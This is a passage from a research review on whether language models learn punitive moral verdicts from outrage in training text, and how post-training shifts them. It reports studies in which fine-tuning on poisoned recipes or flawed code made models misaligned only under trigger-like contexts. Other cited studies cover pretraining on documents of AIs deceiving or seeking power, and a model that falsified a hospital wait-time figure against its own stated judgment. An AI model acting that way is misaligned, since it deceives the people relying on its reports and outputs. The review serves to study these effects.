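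A follow-up, *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (Wu and Shi, 2026), found the same charitable tendency in Gemma 4 12B and four recent Claude models, including Claude Fable 5.1. It also compared how often malice appeared in people's and Gemma's explanations when the question didn't ask about it. For a similar story about an insurance employee, 8.5 to 16.3 percent of people's explanations mentioned a wish to harm, embarrass or get back at the colleagues, depending on what the employee did, compared with at most 1 percent of Gemma's.

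Gemma could identify malice when the story gave evidence of it. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the employee held a grudge, 55 to 93 percent of Gemma's explanations mentioned a hostile motive. Adding an irrelevant sentence about moving an armchair had almost no effect. An outraged reader, by contrast, assumes a bad motive even when the story doesn't give one.

Gemma's internal activity might still have represented malice that post-training had trained it not to report. To check this, Wu and Shi trained simple detectors to recognize motives in that activity. They used 70 everyday events, each written in four versions with different reasons for the person's action. They then applied the detectors just before Gemma rated the physician's motives.

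On this scale, a typical text that states a motive scores 1, and a typical text that states its opposite scores 0. When the physician reported the fraud within the clinic, the hostility detector gave 0.10 and Gemma's own rating was −0.02. That difference is small enough to be chance, so there was no sign of hidden suspicion. Gemma did exaggerate the good motives. It rated concern for others at 0.79, while the detector gave 0.05.

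The base version of Gemma showed no more internal sign of suspecting malice than the assistant version did. If pretraining on angry text had taught the model to suspect malice, one would expect the base version to show it. But this result comes from one model with 12 billion parameters, and the detectors may miss suspicion that the model represents in some other way.

Wu and Dreher don't know why models are so charitable. They mention training text, post-training, and how models interpret the prompt and use rating scales as possible causes. A model that assumes good motives can still be strict about acts. It might describe Peter kindly but still tell his coworkers to confront him, because it applies a rule against taking credit for other people's work.

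These studies are a weak test of how models judge wrongdoers, though, because most people approve of reporting fraud. The physician who stays silent is a closer comparison, and Gemma judged him less favorably. It rated him as less hostile than people did, but it also rated his concern for others 0.85 points lower. When the insurance employee stayed silent, all of Gemma's explanations named self-interest, compared with 81 percent of people's. The person most like Peter is the colleague who sent the false bills, but neither study included questions about his motives.

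## Does training on condemning text change a model's verdicts?

Even a close resemblance between a model's verdicts and people's doesn't show where the model's verdicts come from. *Road rage against the machine* (2025) reports that GPT-4 blames a driverless car more than a human driver for the same harm, as people did in earlier experiments in the United States and China. GPT-4 may have learned this bias from what people write about machines. But GPT-3.5, which also learned from a lot of human text, didn't show it, and the paper suggests that people and models may share the bias for different reasons.

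To find out whether condemning text makes models harsher, researchers would have to vary the amount of it in a model's training and see whether the verdicts change. They don't seem to have done this and measured punishment. They have varied other kinds of text, such as partisan news, toxic posts and popular tweets, and those experiments show how widely one kind of training text can affect a model's behavior.

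### Why more condemnation needn't mean harsher advice

During pretraining, a model learns which verdicts tend to follow in which kind of text. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) describes this as inferring a hidden document type. For example, given that Einstein was German and Gandhi was Indian, GPT-3 can continue "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". On this account, the first two statements make it probable that the text is something like a set of short biographies, in which a nationality follows a name.

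A model that had learned its corpus perfectly would average over all the types of document that a prompt might belong to:

P(verdict | prompt) = Σ P(type | prompt) × P(verdict | type, prompt)

The sum weights each type's usual verdict by how probable that type is, given the prompt. That probability depends on how common the type is in the corpus and how well the prompt fits it.

Suppose every document in a corpus responds to some wrong, and 80 percent of documents from pile-on threads condemn the wrongdoer, compared with 30 percent of all others. If pile-on threads make up 10 percent of the corpus, 35 percent of all documents condemn the wrongdoer (0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 30). If the threads' share grows to 30 percent, 45 percent of all documents do.

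Suppose a user asks an assistant for advice about Peter, in wording that is ten times as likely outside threads as inside them. In the first corpus, the probability that such a prompt belongs to a thread is 0.1 / (0.1 + 10 × 0.9), or 1.1 percent. In the second, it is 0.3 / (0.3 + 10 × 0.7), or 4.1 percent. The model therefore condemns Peter with a probability of about 30.5 percent after training on the first corpus and 32 percent after training on the second. Condemnation is 10 percentage points more common in the second corpus than in the first, but only 1.5 points more common in the model's advice.

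For any two types of text, the probability of a condemning verdict is

*e* + (*c* − *e*) × *s* / (*s* + *k*(1 − *s*))

where *s* is the threads' share of the corpus, *c* is the rate of condemnation in threads, *e* is the rate elsewhere, and *k* is how many times likelier the prompt is outside threads than inside them. The table gives the results for four kinds of prompt, using the same invented rates.

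| Prompt | Condemning verdicts with 10% threads | Condemning verdicts with 30% threads |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times likelier outside threads (*k* = 10) | 30.5% | 32.1% |
| Twice as likely outside threads (*k* = 2) | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Equally likely in both (*k* = 1) | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Ten times likelier inside threads (*k* = 0.1) | 56.3% | 70.5% |

The extra threads add 14 points when the prompt sounds like a forum post. This would fit with models being harsh about the everyday quarrels in NormReact but lenient in mock trials.

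Longer prompts usually separate the types better because each clue multiplies *k*. If each sentence of a prompt is 1.5 times as likely outside threads as in them, and the sentences count as independent evidence, six sentences make the prompt about 11 times as likely outside threads. Xie and colleagues prove something similar for prompts made up of several examples. As the number of examples grows, the model's answer approaches the best answer for the right type, provided that each example gives more evidence for that type than the prompt's unnatural form gives against it. When the types are too similar to meet this condition, longer examples still reduce the error.

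The proof assumes that the model fits its corpus exactly, and Xie and colleagues tested the result on artificial text. The proof also applies to a base model, before post-training changes which answers the model prefers.

### Do real models keep kinds of text apart?

Real models adjust what they write to the apparent source. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) sampled 4,096 short texts from models with 1.6 billion parameters and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. Texts were less toxic on average when the prompt began with Wikipedia's web address, even for a model pretrained without source labels. The effect was stronger in a model whose training documents had each begun with their source site's address.

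Both models had learned from toxic and civil pages, and a few characters were enough to make them favor the civil ones. Gao and colleagues found that scrambled addresses also worked as labels, so the labels apparently mattered during training because they grouped documents from the same source.

Behavior learned from harmful examples can also stay tied to its context. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20 percent of which contained a poisonous ingredient and were all for fish or seafood. The researchers then asked questions unrelated to cooking and counted harmful or otherwise misaligned answers. No answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a road trip, but 8.7 percent were when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

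They found the same pattern with computer code. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of ordinary helpful answers and code with hidden security flaws. Even when 90 percent of the examples were flawed code, fewer than 0.4 percent of the model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned. When the questions came with an instruction to format the answer as code, 22 percent of answers were misaligned after training on 20 percent flawed code, and 25 percent after training on 90 percent.

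In these experiments, the resemblance between the prompt and the harmful examples mattered far more than the share of harmful examples. A model trained partly on pile-ons might therefore pass an ordinary test of harshness and still be severe when a user writes like a forum member. It could also be severe about wrongs that never came up in the threads it was trained on, since the misaligned answers went well beyond bad recipes and unsafe code.

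These experiments fine-tuned models on deliberately harmful examples. A pretraining corpus, by contrast, mixes thousands of kinds of text, and the boundaries between them are much less clear than the one between fish and other food.

### Where the separation could fail

The most obvious weak point is that people who ask chatbots for advice often write like people who ask forums. Anna might tell an assistant the whole story of her report, quote Peter's excuse and ask whether she is overreacting. Almost every sentence would fit an AITA post, so *k* could be close to 1 or below it. A one-line question such as "Was Peter wrong?" is also a problem, because it contains too few clues to favor any kind of text.

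Source labels don't necessarily solve this. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that, in tests on artificial languages, models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a document's hidden type from a short prompt, but about as good with longer prompts. Labeling every forum thread could therefore make condemnation easier to avoid when a label is present, and perhaps harder to avoid in a brief question without one.

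Condemnation can also spread from threads into other text. Journalists quote pile-ons, and bloggers and columnists repeat their conclusions. If this raises the rate of condemnation outside threads from 30 to 35 percent, and threads make up 30 percent of the corpus, the probability that the model condemns Peter when a user asks for advice rises from 32 to about 37 percent. This is about three times the effect of tripling the number of threads.

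A model might also learn something from threads that it applies everywhere. For example, a belief that people get fired for taking credit could affect its answer to a calm request for advice as much as its answer to an angry post. The formula allows for this because the verdicts for each type can change, but the worked example leaves it out by holding *e* fixed.

Confining a behavior to one context also seems to require examples of where it doesn't apply. GPT-4o fine-tuned only on flawed code gave misaligned answers to questions unrelated to programming. When the data also included harmless examples, they apparently taught the model to limit the behavior to code.

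### Three models trained on one forum

A website from 2022 is the most direct demonstration that training on condemning text can produce condemning verdicts. For the site, the internet artist Morry Kolman and the developer Alex Petros fine-tuned three copies of GPT-3, then OpenAI's best-known language model, on posts and comments from AITA. They trained one copy only on comments that blamed the poster, one only on comments that cleared the poster, and one on both.

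*Are You The Asshole Training Data* describes a dataset filtered from more than 100,000 pairs of posts and comments. The filter kept only pairs in which the comment opened with the forum's abbreviation for a verdict, such as YTA ("You're the Asshole"). It kept "YTA and it's not even close" but excluded a comment that began "Well I think YTA because". This made the verdicts easy to sort, but it probably also favored commenters who were sure of themselves over those who weighed both sides first.

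The condemning model found fault with almost anything. Tech Brew's *Fan of r/AmItheAsshole?*, an interview with Kolman and Petros, gives the example of someone who brought homemade chicken noodle soup to a sick friend, who liked it and said it helped. The model replied, "You're the Asshole—that's some bullshit soup advice right there." When users wrote that they had saved someone's life, it often accused them of doing it for praise. The absolving model was just as one-sided in users' favor. When Kolman and Petros wrote as Elon Musk wanting to buy Twitter, it approved, on the grounds that he just wanted a platform for free speech.

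The accusation about praise is notable because models usually attribute good motives to people, as in the whistleblower experiments. GPT-3 evidently could explain a good deed uncharitably once its examples called for it. So it either could already assume the worst or learned to do so easily from forum comments.

But the result was almost guaranteed, because the condemning model's training data included no comments that cleared anyone, and users wrote to it in the same form as the posts in that data. In the formula, *s* is 1 and *c* is 100 percent, so the verdict is condemnation whatever the value of *k*. A model trained on a real corpus would also learn from the more numerous comments that clear the poster, and from novels, rulings and advice columns.

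The model trained on both kinds of comment is closer to that situation. Comparing how often it blamed posters with how often its training comments did would have shown whether fine-tuning exaggerated the forum's harshness or only copied it. Kolman and Petros wanted to show visitors how skewed data affects a model, and they told Tech Brew about their favorite answers, not rates. Fine-tuning was also the last stage of training for these models, whereas developers train today's assistants further after they have learned from forums.

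### Popular tweets and "brain rot"

Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, address the worry about social media more directly, because they trained models on popular posts. From a public collection of a million tweets, they built two sets of 1.22 million tokens each. The "junk" set contained tweets of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, retweets, replies and quotes combined. The control set contained tweets of more than 100 tokens with no likes, retweets, replies or quotes.

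The researchers further pretrained four small models on one set or the other, then briefly trained them on example answers. They gave the models a multiple-choice personality test, along with tests of reasoning, memory for long texts and willingness to follow harmful instructions. On the personality test, one of the models, Llama 3 8B, scored 2.2 out of 100 for psychopathy without training on any tweets and 75.7 after training on the junk set.

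It also scored 39.7 after training on the control set, which was made up of long tweets that nobody had liked or shared. Those tweets raised the score by 37.5 points, about half of the total increase of 73.5. So further training on tweets, or further training of any kind, had a large effect whether or not the tweets were popular.

The score didn't rise steadily with the amount of junk either. It was 39.3 with 20 percent junk, 29.4 with 50 percent and 74.1 with 80 percent. In a second version of the experiment, GPT-4o-mini sorted tweets by quality instead, counting exaggerated claims, clickbait and showing off as junk. Llama's psychopathy score was then 46.1 with only junk and 9.3 with 80 percent junk, its lowest after any training on tweets. Swings this large suggest that the score is a noisy measure of what a model has learned.

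Popular tweets may contain more outrage than ignored ones, since tweets with moral-emotional words tend to be shared more. But Xing and colleagues didn't measure outrage in either set, and the junk tweets were also much shorter. When they tested popularity and length separately, short tweets raised Llama's score for following harmful instructions by 28.6 points and popular tweets raised it by 6.4. If outrage caused the damage, one would expect popularity to matter more than length. It did on a reasoning test, but reasoning is not where outrage should have its main effect.

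None of the tests included a question about how a wrongdoer should be punished, and a model with a high psychopathy score wouldn't necessarily recommend harsh punishment. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) describes models fine-tuned to show psychopathy, narcissism or Machiavellianism. In dilemmas where both moral rules and the overall consequences counted against doing harm, these models endorsed the harmful act 44 percent of the time, compared with 22 percent before fine-tuning. A model that readily endorses harm might also judge Peter leniently for what he did to Anna.

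### Partisan news and toxic forums

Text can change a model's judgments without being abusive. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) further pretrained two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, on six collections of text. Three came from news outlets and three from Reddit, with one left-leaning, one right-leaning and one centrist collection in each group. The researchers had used a classifier to remove hateful posts. After the training, they scored the models' responses to 62 political statements on two scales from −10 to 10, one for economic and one for social issues.

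Models generally moved toward the political leaning of the text. The largest change was in RoBERTa, whose score on the social scale, where lower is more liberal, fell from 2.97 to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts. Most changes were much smaller. Reddit text moved RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 points on average, and news moved it by 0.64. Training on more partisan text, or going through the same text more times, didn't push RoBERTa to the extremes.

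This is some evidence that a model can pick up moral attitudes from polite text, so training on a corpus without insults could still make a model harsher. It also suggests that the effect may level off. If condemnation behaves like partisanship, doubling the number of angry threads would not double a model's harshness.

The partisan text also slightly affected how well the models detected hate speech against different groups. Feng and colleagues trained versions of RoBERTa for this task, using the same labeled examples for each. Overall accuracy was nearly the same, but versions pretrained on left-leaning text tended to be better at recognizing hate speech against Black people and other minorities, while those pretrained on right-leaning text tended to be better when the targets were white people or men. Most gaps were a few percentage points or less. A corpus could also teach a model to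 condemn the wrongs its most vocal writers care about and overlook others, and the model's average harshness might then barely change.

Openly toxic training text most clearly affects a model's tone. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with a billion parameters on a fixed amount of cleaned web text, then added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive content, to the training mix. They increased the share of 4chan text from 0 to 25 percent in steps of 5 points. At 10 percent, the toxicity of the models' output rose from 41 to 50 out of 100 on one set of prompts and from 31 to 46 on another. Both sets were designed to bring out toxic replies, so the increase could be smaller for ordinary questions.

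The models trained on more 4chan text were also better at recognizing toxic statements. Training on condemning text could similarly make a model better both at writing a pile-on and at telling when a reaction has gone too far. Which ability affects its advice would depend partly on post-training. Li and colleagues found that post-training could reduce toxicity more easily in the models that had seen some 4chan text.

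Tone can change separately from other features of a reply. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) examines models that write replies meant to discourage toxic comments. Fine-tuning on Reddit text made the replies more toxic. Fine-tuning on a different dataset didn't, but it removed more of the moderator-like language from the replies. Training on angry threads might likewise change a model's tone without changing the penalties it recommends.

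### Descriptions of AI and its users

The experiment closest in method to a test of the claim is in *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which varied the training text about AI systems. The researchers pretrained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. For one version, they added 1 percent more text, made up of artificial documents in which AI systems do things such as deceive people or seek power. They then described similar situations to the models and asked them to choose between an acceptable and a harmful action.

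On questions that matched the situations in the extra documents, the standard model chose the harmful action 45 percent of the time, and the model trained with those documents chose it 51 percent of the time. On questions about other situations, both models chose it 40 percent of the time. If condemnation works in the same way, a hundred thousand threads about stolen credit might make a model slightly harsher toward Peter and have no effect on its verdict about a cruel joke.

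Other changes to the corpus had larger effects. Removing most text about AI lowered the rate from 45 to 31 percent on the matching questions and from 40 to 22 percent on the others. The filter removed neutral discussion of AI as well as stories about evil machines, so the negative text may not account for all the difference. Adding 1 percent of documents in which AI systems behave well lowered the rates further, to 9 and 6 percent.

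Good examples therefore changed the models much more than bad ones did, and their effect carried over to new situations. A corpus with a lot of condemning text might still produce a mild model if it also contained enough text showing people respond to wrongdoing with restraint. The analogy to outrage is imperfect because the documents depicted AI systems and the models answered as AI assistants. Angry commenters are people, so their example may influence an assistant less.

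Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, instead varied what a model learned about people. They wrote four sets of about 12,000 documents on how people use AI, including news articles, policy briefs and forum threads. The sets described the same tasks and differed mainly in the motives they gave the users. In one, people mostly wanted to exploit others. In the other three, they wanted to help others, advance their own legitimate goals or just finish the task.

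The researchers fine-tuned a copy of Qwen3-32B on each set and asked it to judge the intentions behind various requests. The copy trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 percent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 percent for each of the other models. The other models were more likely to attribute bad intentions to an ambiguous request when the user had a history of exploitative ones, but that history made no difference to this model's judgments.

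This result is the strongest evidence that the separation between kinds of text can fail, because training on articles and reports affected how the model judged a person making a request. It also changed what the model said about users in general. When exploitative documents made up only 1 percent of the fine-tuning text, the model endorsed the claim that users are mostly exploitative 64 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent after training on web text alone.

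The accusation seems to have mattered more than the gloomy tone. Kumar and colleagues trained other copies on emotional accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, which didn't become nearly as suspicious. A model might therefore keep its view of people intact after training on a corpus full of grief, but not after training on one full of claims that people act out of malice.

Even so, suspicion didn't make the model consistently strict. It was somewhat less helpful than the original model with harmless requests, but much more helpful with malicious ones. An outraged person would presumably refuse malicious requests. The model may have learned to treat exploitation as normal, because the people in these documents exploit others without necessarily facing anyone's anger. A pile-on teaches a different lesson, since it consists mostly of people objecting.

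Ordinary pretraining doesn't seem to make models this suspicious, judging by the whistleblower experiments. Perhaps accusations in a real corpus are too rare, or too closely tied to particular threads, to have the effect that a 1 percent share of uniform documents had in fine-tuning.

### Varying condemnation itself

Researchers could adapt the design of *Social Priors* to test the claim about outrage. They would write several versions of the same documents, describing the same wrongs in the same detail and changing only how people respond. They would need to vary anger and punishment independently. In one version, angry commenters would call Peter a disgrace and he would lose his job. In another, they would be just as angry but he would only have to apologize. Two more versions would pair calm commenters with the same two outcomes.

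If anger makes models harsh, both angry versions should lead to harsher recommendations than the calm ones. If models instead learn which penalty is normal, the versions in which Peter loses his job should lead to harsher recommendations, whatever their tone. A pile-on usually combines anger with a demand for punishment, so it is hard to separate the two explanations using text collected from the web.

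The researchers would mix each version into ordinary pretraining text at several doses, since a model fine-tuned on nothing else would have the same problem as the AITA models. They would then ask the models how wrong an act was, how much the person was to blame and what should happen next. The acts would include wrongs that were in the documents and others that weren't, and the researchers would present each question once as a forum post and once as a request for advice. If the models recommended harsher punishments only in the forum posts, angry threads would be a poor explanation for harshness in ordinary advice.

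## What post-training keeps, removes and adds

An experiment like this could show that training on angry threads makes a base model harsher, but most people only use assistants, which have also had post-training. Post-training could remove the harshness, leave it in place or add more.

### How post-training can change a verdict

Developers usually begin post-training with example answers. If the people who write them are patient with wrongdoers, the model will tend to write patient answers too.

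Next, developers use raters' comparisons of answers to train a reward model, a language model that scores answers by how much people would like them. Further training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. This would make a model's verdicts softer if raters value sympathy, or harsher if they take severity for moral seriousness.

Some developers also write rules about harmful conduct and train the model on answers that follow those rules. A rule against demeaning people could make the model's judgments gentler, but a rule to call out harassment could lead it to condemn a tactless joke.

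Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give a formula for the ideal result of training on reward scores. For two possible answers, it comes down to

odds after training = odds before training × exp(*β* × *d*)

where *d* is the difference between the answers' scores, and *β* is larger when developers let training move the model further from its starting point.

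Suppose that two base models condemn Peter 35 and 45 percent of the time, the same rates at which documents condemned the wrongdoer in the last section's two invented corpora. If the reward scores divide the odds of condemnation by 4, the assistants condemn him 12 and 17 percent of the time. If the scores divide the odds by 100, the rates fall to 0.5 and 0.8 percent. The odds are still about 1.5 times as high for the second assistant, but no user would notice the difference. If the scores multiply the odds by 4, the rates rise to 68 and 77 percent. Post-training of this kind never completely erases what a model learned in pretraining, but it can make the effect too small to matter.

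### Reward models start with preferences of their own

The example assumes that both models train on the same scores. But developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, so the reward model's scores may also depend on what the language model learned in pretraining.

Christian and colleagues studied ten leading open reward models, all built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models. They asked, "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer. The same developer had trained two of the models on the same human comparisons, but the one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama gave its highest to "Freedom".

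The researchers repeated this with 54 prompts, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They used word lists from psychology to compare words about personal achievement, such as "success", with words about relationships, such as "friends". Llama-based models ranked achievement words higher than Gemma-based models did and relationship words lower, with differences of 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Small base versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same pattern, so it began in pretraining.

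The results for moral words were less clear. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both when asked for the greatest thing and when asked for the worst. This looks more like a general preference for certain words than like a value.

Christian and colleagues tested whether more human feedback would remove the difference by training their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, with identical settings and between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. In the training run they followed most closely, the difference narrowed at first, then leveled off about a third of the way through. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. Reward models built on Alibaba's Qwen models still differed from the others after that many.

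A base model that had learned harshness from angry threads could therefore pass it on both to the assistant and to the reward model that scores the assistant's answers. The study doesn't show that this happens, because it measured preferences for single words, not blame or punishment, and didn't identify the training text behind the differences.

### Moral concepts before and after

Post-training also changes how models represent moral concepts internally, and the changes differ between model families. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared the base and assistant versions of seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model about 200 short scenarios for each of five moral foundations, such as care and loyalty, and averaged its internal activity to find a direction for each foundation. They then checked, for example,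 whether Reddit comments that people had labeled as about care scored higher along the care direction than other comments.

In every base model, all five directions separated the comments, by 0.16 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is the typical spread of the scores. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training increased the separation for care by 0.35. In Qwen 2.5 7B, post-training reduced the separation for all five foundations, by 0.09 to 0.34.

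The researchers also added these directions to the models' activity while the models answered a moral questionnaire. The same addition changed the answers of Llama 3.1 8B more than three times as much after post-training as before. In the Qwen models, post-training reduced the effect to between a quarter and a half of its original size.

Pretraining therefore gives models distinct moral concepts, and post-training makes some of them more influential and others less. This suggests that post-training could also strengthen a harsh tendency in one model family and weaken it in another, and averaging results across assistants would hide both effects. It isn't evidence that models are harsh, since a model can distinguish cruelty from disloyalty and be lenient about both.

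### What survives identical post-training

Tice and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They pretrained models on extra documents about AI systems, then gave every version the same post-training, first on 2.15 million example conversations and then on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers.

Before post-training, the standard model made harmful choices 36 percentage points more often than the model trained on text about well-behaved AI systems. Afterward, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the standard model made them 34 percent of the time and the other model 9 percent, so post-training had closed about a third of the gap, leaving 25 points.

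The documents about badly behaved AI systems made the base model slightly worse, but after post-training it chose the harmful action less often than the standard model did. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has seen plenty of bad behavior early on may be easier to train not to behave badly, which would also fit the results with 4chan text. The increase in harmful choices could persist after post-training if the researchers added the documents only near the end of pretraining.

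A corpus full of condemnation might therefore produce a milder assistant than a corpus without it, at least if post-training treats harshness as a fault. But post-training may not treat it that way. The safety examples in this study mostly concerned toxic language and dangerous requests, and Tice and colleagues think this is why post-training had little effect on some of the behavior they tested. A polite recommendation to dismiss Peter is neither toxic nor dangerous in that sense, so similar examples would probably not change it.

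### Two assistants from one base model

Different post-training can also give the same base model different moral behavior. *Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested whether models act on their own moral judgments. In one scenario, Dana works at a hospital that will receive a bonus and keep three jobs if its average emergency-room wait is under 30 minutes. The true average is 38 minutes. A model first judged what Dana should do and then, in a separate conversation, chose an action as Dana.

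Olmo 3 7B judged the honest figure to be right but usually entered 29 minutes. About one time in five across the scenarios used for this comparison, it did what it had judged to be wrong. Meta's assistant version of Llama 3.1 8B also acted against its own judgments. Tulu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI made from the same base model, showed no detectable gap between its judgments and its actions.

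The two Llama assistants were pretrained on exactly the same web pages, so the difference between them must come from post-training. Differences in how Anthropic and Meta post-trained their assistants could also explain why Claude predicted less condemnation than Llama 4 Scout in Rai and colleagues' NormReact, even if the two pretraining corpora contained equal amounts of outrage.

### Biases that only the assistant shows

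Some moral biases seem to be absent from base models and to appear during post-training. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) describes four experiments in which Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave people and four assistants a series of moral dilemmas. The assistants endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

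The assistants also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* reports that, in dilemmas adapted from AITA, asking about doing something rather than not doing it changed people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average. It changed the models' answers by 9.8 to 33.7 points.

To find the source of the two biases, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version had both biases, and the base version had neither. Centaur, a version fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments, also had neither, so fine-tuning alone did not cause them. The study's abstract, reprinted in *Normalizing* (Lewis, 2025), concludes that the biases "likely arise from fine-tuning models for chatbot applications", but results from one model family are not enough to be certain.

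A tendency to answer "no" can make the same model look harsh or lenient, depending on the question. "No" is the lenient answer when someone asks whether Peter should lose his job, but the harsh one when they ask whether an apology would be enough. A preference for doing nothing should make models more lenient, so it can't explain why they recommended so much confrontation in NormReact.

Newer models have more varied biases. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google on 20 dilemmas, independently varying the question, the order of the options and their labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaned heavily toward "no" when it answered without reasoning first, but almost entirely because of the word itself and the order of the options. GPT-5.6 Luna seemed unbiased on the usual test, but once Huang balanced the words, labels and order,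 it showed a bias of 0.42, out of a maximum of 1, toward agreeing with whatever the question proposed. Such a model might agree both that Peter should be dismissed and that he should stay.

The models' free-text decisions closely matched their numerical ratings. A study of punishment could avoid much of the problem by asking an open-ended question about what should happen to Peter.

### Harmful side effects

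Another bias, the Knobe effect, is more closely related to blame. People are more likely to call a side effect intentional when it is harmful than when it is helpful, even if the person who caused it didn't care either way. *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability* (Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli, 2025) looked for this effect in the base and assistant versions of several models. In one of its 80 scenarios, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline, knowing that it will kill babies and not caring. The models rated how intentionally he caused the deaths, from 0 to 10.

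The table shows how much higher the average rating was for harmful side effects than for helpful ones. An earlier study of 22 people, using some of the same scenarios, found a difference of 3.15.

| Model | Base version | Assistant version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The researchers then copied the base version's internal activity at one layer into the assistant version and let it finish the calculation. At the best layer, this reduced the difference to 0.03 or less in the three smaller models. The copied activity replaces the results of all earlier layers, so the bias needn't be in a single layer.

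If Peter knew that Anna would miss a promotion and didn't care, an assistant would probably be more inclined than its base model to say that he harmed her intentionally. Intentional harm usually attracts more blame, so post-training seems to add severity here. But except for the larger Gemma, the assistants showed a weaker effect than people did, or one only slightly stronger, so post-training may have made them more like people in this respect rather than harsher than people.

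### Why base models are hard to question

The base versions may have shown only small differences because they produced plausible numbers regardless of the story. Their average ratings all fell between 3.5 and 5.6, near the middle of the scale, which is consistent with that explanation. Post-training could then have revealed a bias the models had already learned from web text by teaching them to answer rating questions.

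Raimondi and colleagues also suspect that fine-tuning amplifies something already present. They found that the base versions' internal activity differed little between harmful and helpful scenarios, which is some evidence that the bias really was weak there. But they measured this activity only at the end of the prompt.

Any comparison of punishments would have the same problem, because base models don't reliably answer questions and assistants are designed to take questions in a particular chat format.

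Reblitz-Richardson gave base models a scenario, a list of lettered options and the beginning of an answer, then compared the probabilities of the letters. If the letters together received less than half of the probability, the model counted as not engaging with the options. This method works for base models but can misrepresent assistants. Without the chat format, the gap between judgment and action reversed in Olmo 3 and Tulu 3, even when the scenario contained no pressure to do wrong. It didn't reverse in Meta's version of Llama.

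That is a warning for any study that gives a base model plain text and its assistant version a chat message. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva likewise found that assistants' verdicts depend on how researchers ask for them. Researchers could give both versions the same plain text, then question the assistant again in its normal chat format. Comparing the assistant's two sets of answers would show how much the format matters, and only the remaining difference between the base model and the assistant could count as an effect of post-training. Tice and colleagues dealt with part of the problem in the last stage of pretraining, where they included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that their base models would know the format.

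Records of psychology experiments are a more natural kind of text for a base model to continue. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected such records from 208,021 participants and measured the probability models gave to each person's responses. Base models predicted these responses better than their post-trained versions did in almost every comparison. The average difference was small, at 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason, but it grew from 0.02 in Qwen 2 to 0.16 in Qwen 3.5.

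If this holds for punishment, a current assistant's verdicts should differ more from people's than its base model's do. The study doesn't show whether they would be harsher or more lenient. A difference from the participants' answers isn't necessarily a fault, since the assistant's verdicts could be closer to what the participants would say on reflection.

### From a slight preference to a fixed answer

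Post-training can turn a small difference in raters' preferences into a large difference in answers. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer an answer that firmly condemns Peter and 45 percent prefer one that weighs both sides. The usual way of training a reward model turns this into a score difference of ln(55/45), or about 0.2. If the base model gives each answer half the time and *β* is 10, post-training raises the odds of the firm answer to exp(10 × 0.2), or about 7.4 to 1, so the assistant firmly condemns Peter 88 percent of the time.

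Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, showed a stronger version of this by training three models on only one side of a disagreement about values. The questions described everyday decisions in which, for example, an individualist and a collectivist would choose differently. After a small part of the training, the models chose the side they were trained on for nearly all new questions, even those about work and family, which the researchers had left out of the training.

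The models also became worse at taking the other side when instructed to. In most of these failures, they could no longer identify which answer expressed the assigned view. Teaching them to identify it again restored much of the lost ability and left their usual answers largely unchanged.

An assistant trained to condemn a few kinds of conduct might therefore come to condemn others that its trainers never considered. Asking it to be lenient with Peter might not help much. But the training in this study was deliberately one-sided, whereas developers normally train an assistant for many purposes at once.

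### Three explanations for a punitive bias

Rai and colleagues suggested three causes for the bias in NormReact, and these lead to different predictions about a base model and the assistant made from it.

| Cause | Base model | Assistant | Where harshness should be greatest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outrage in the corpus | Harsher than people | Harsh unless post-training corrects it | Prompts that resemble forum posts |
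| Rewards for decisive answers | Varied verdicts, about as harsh as people's on average | Nearly always the same verdict | Cases where most people already favor a sanction |
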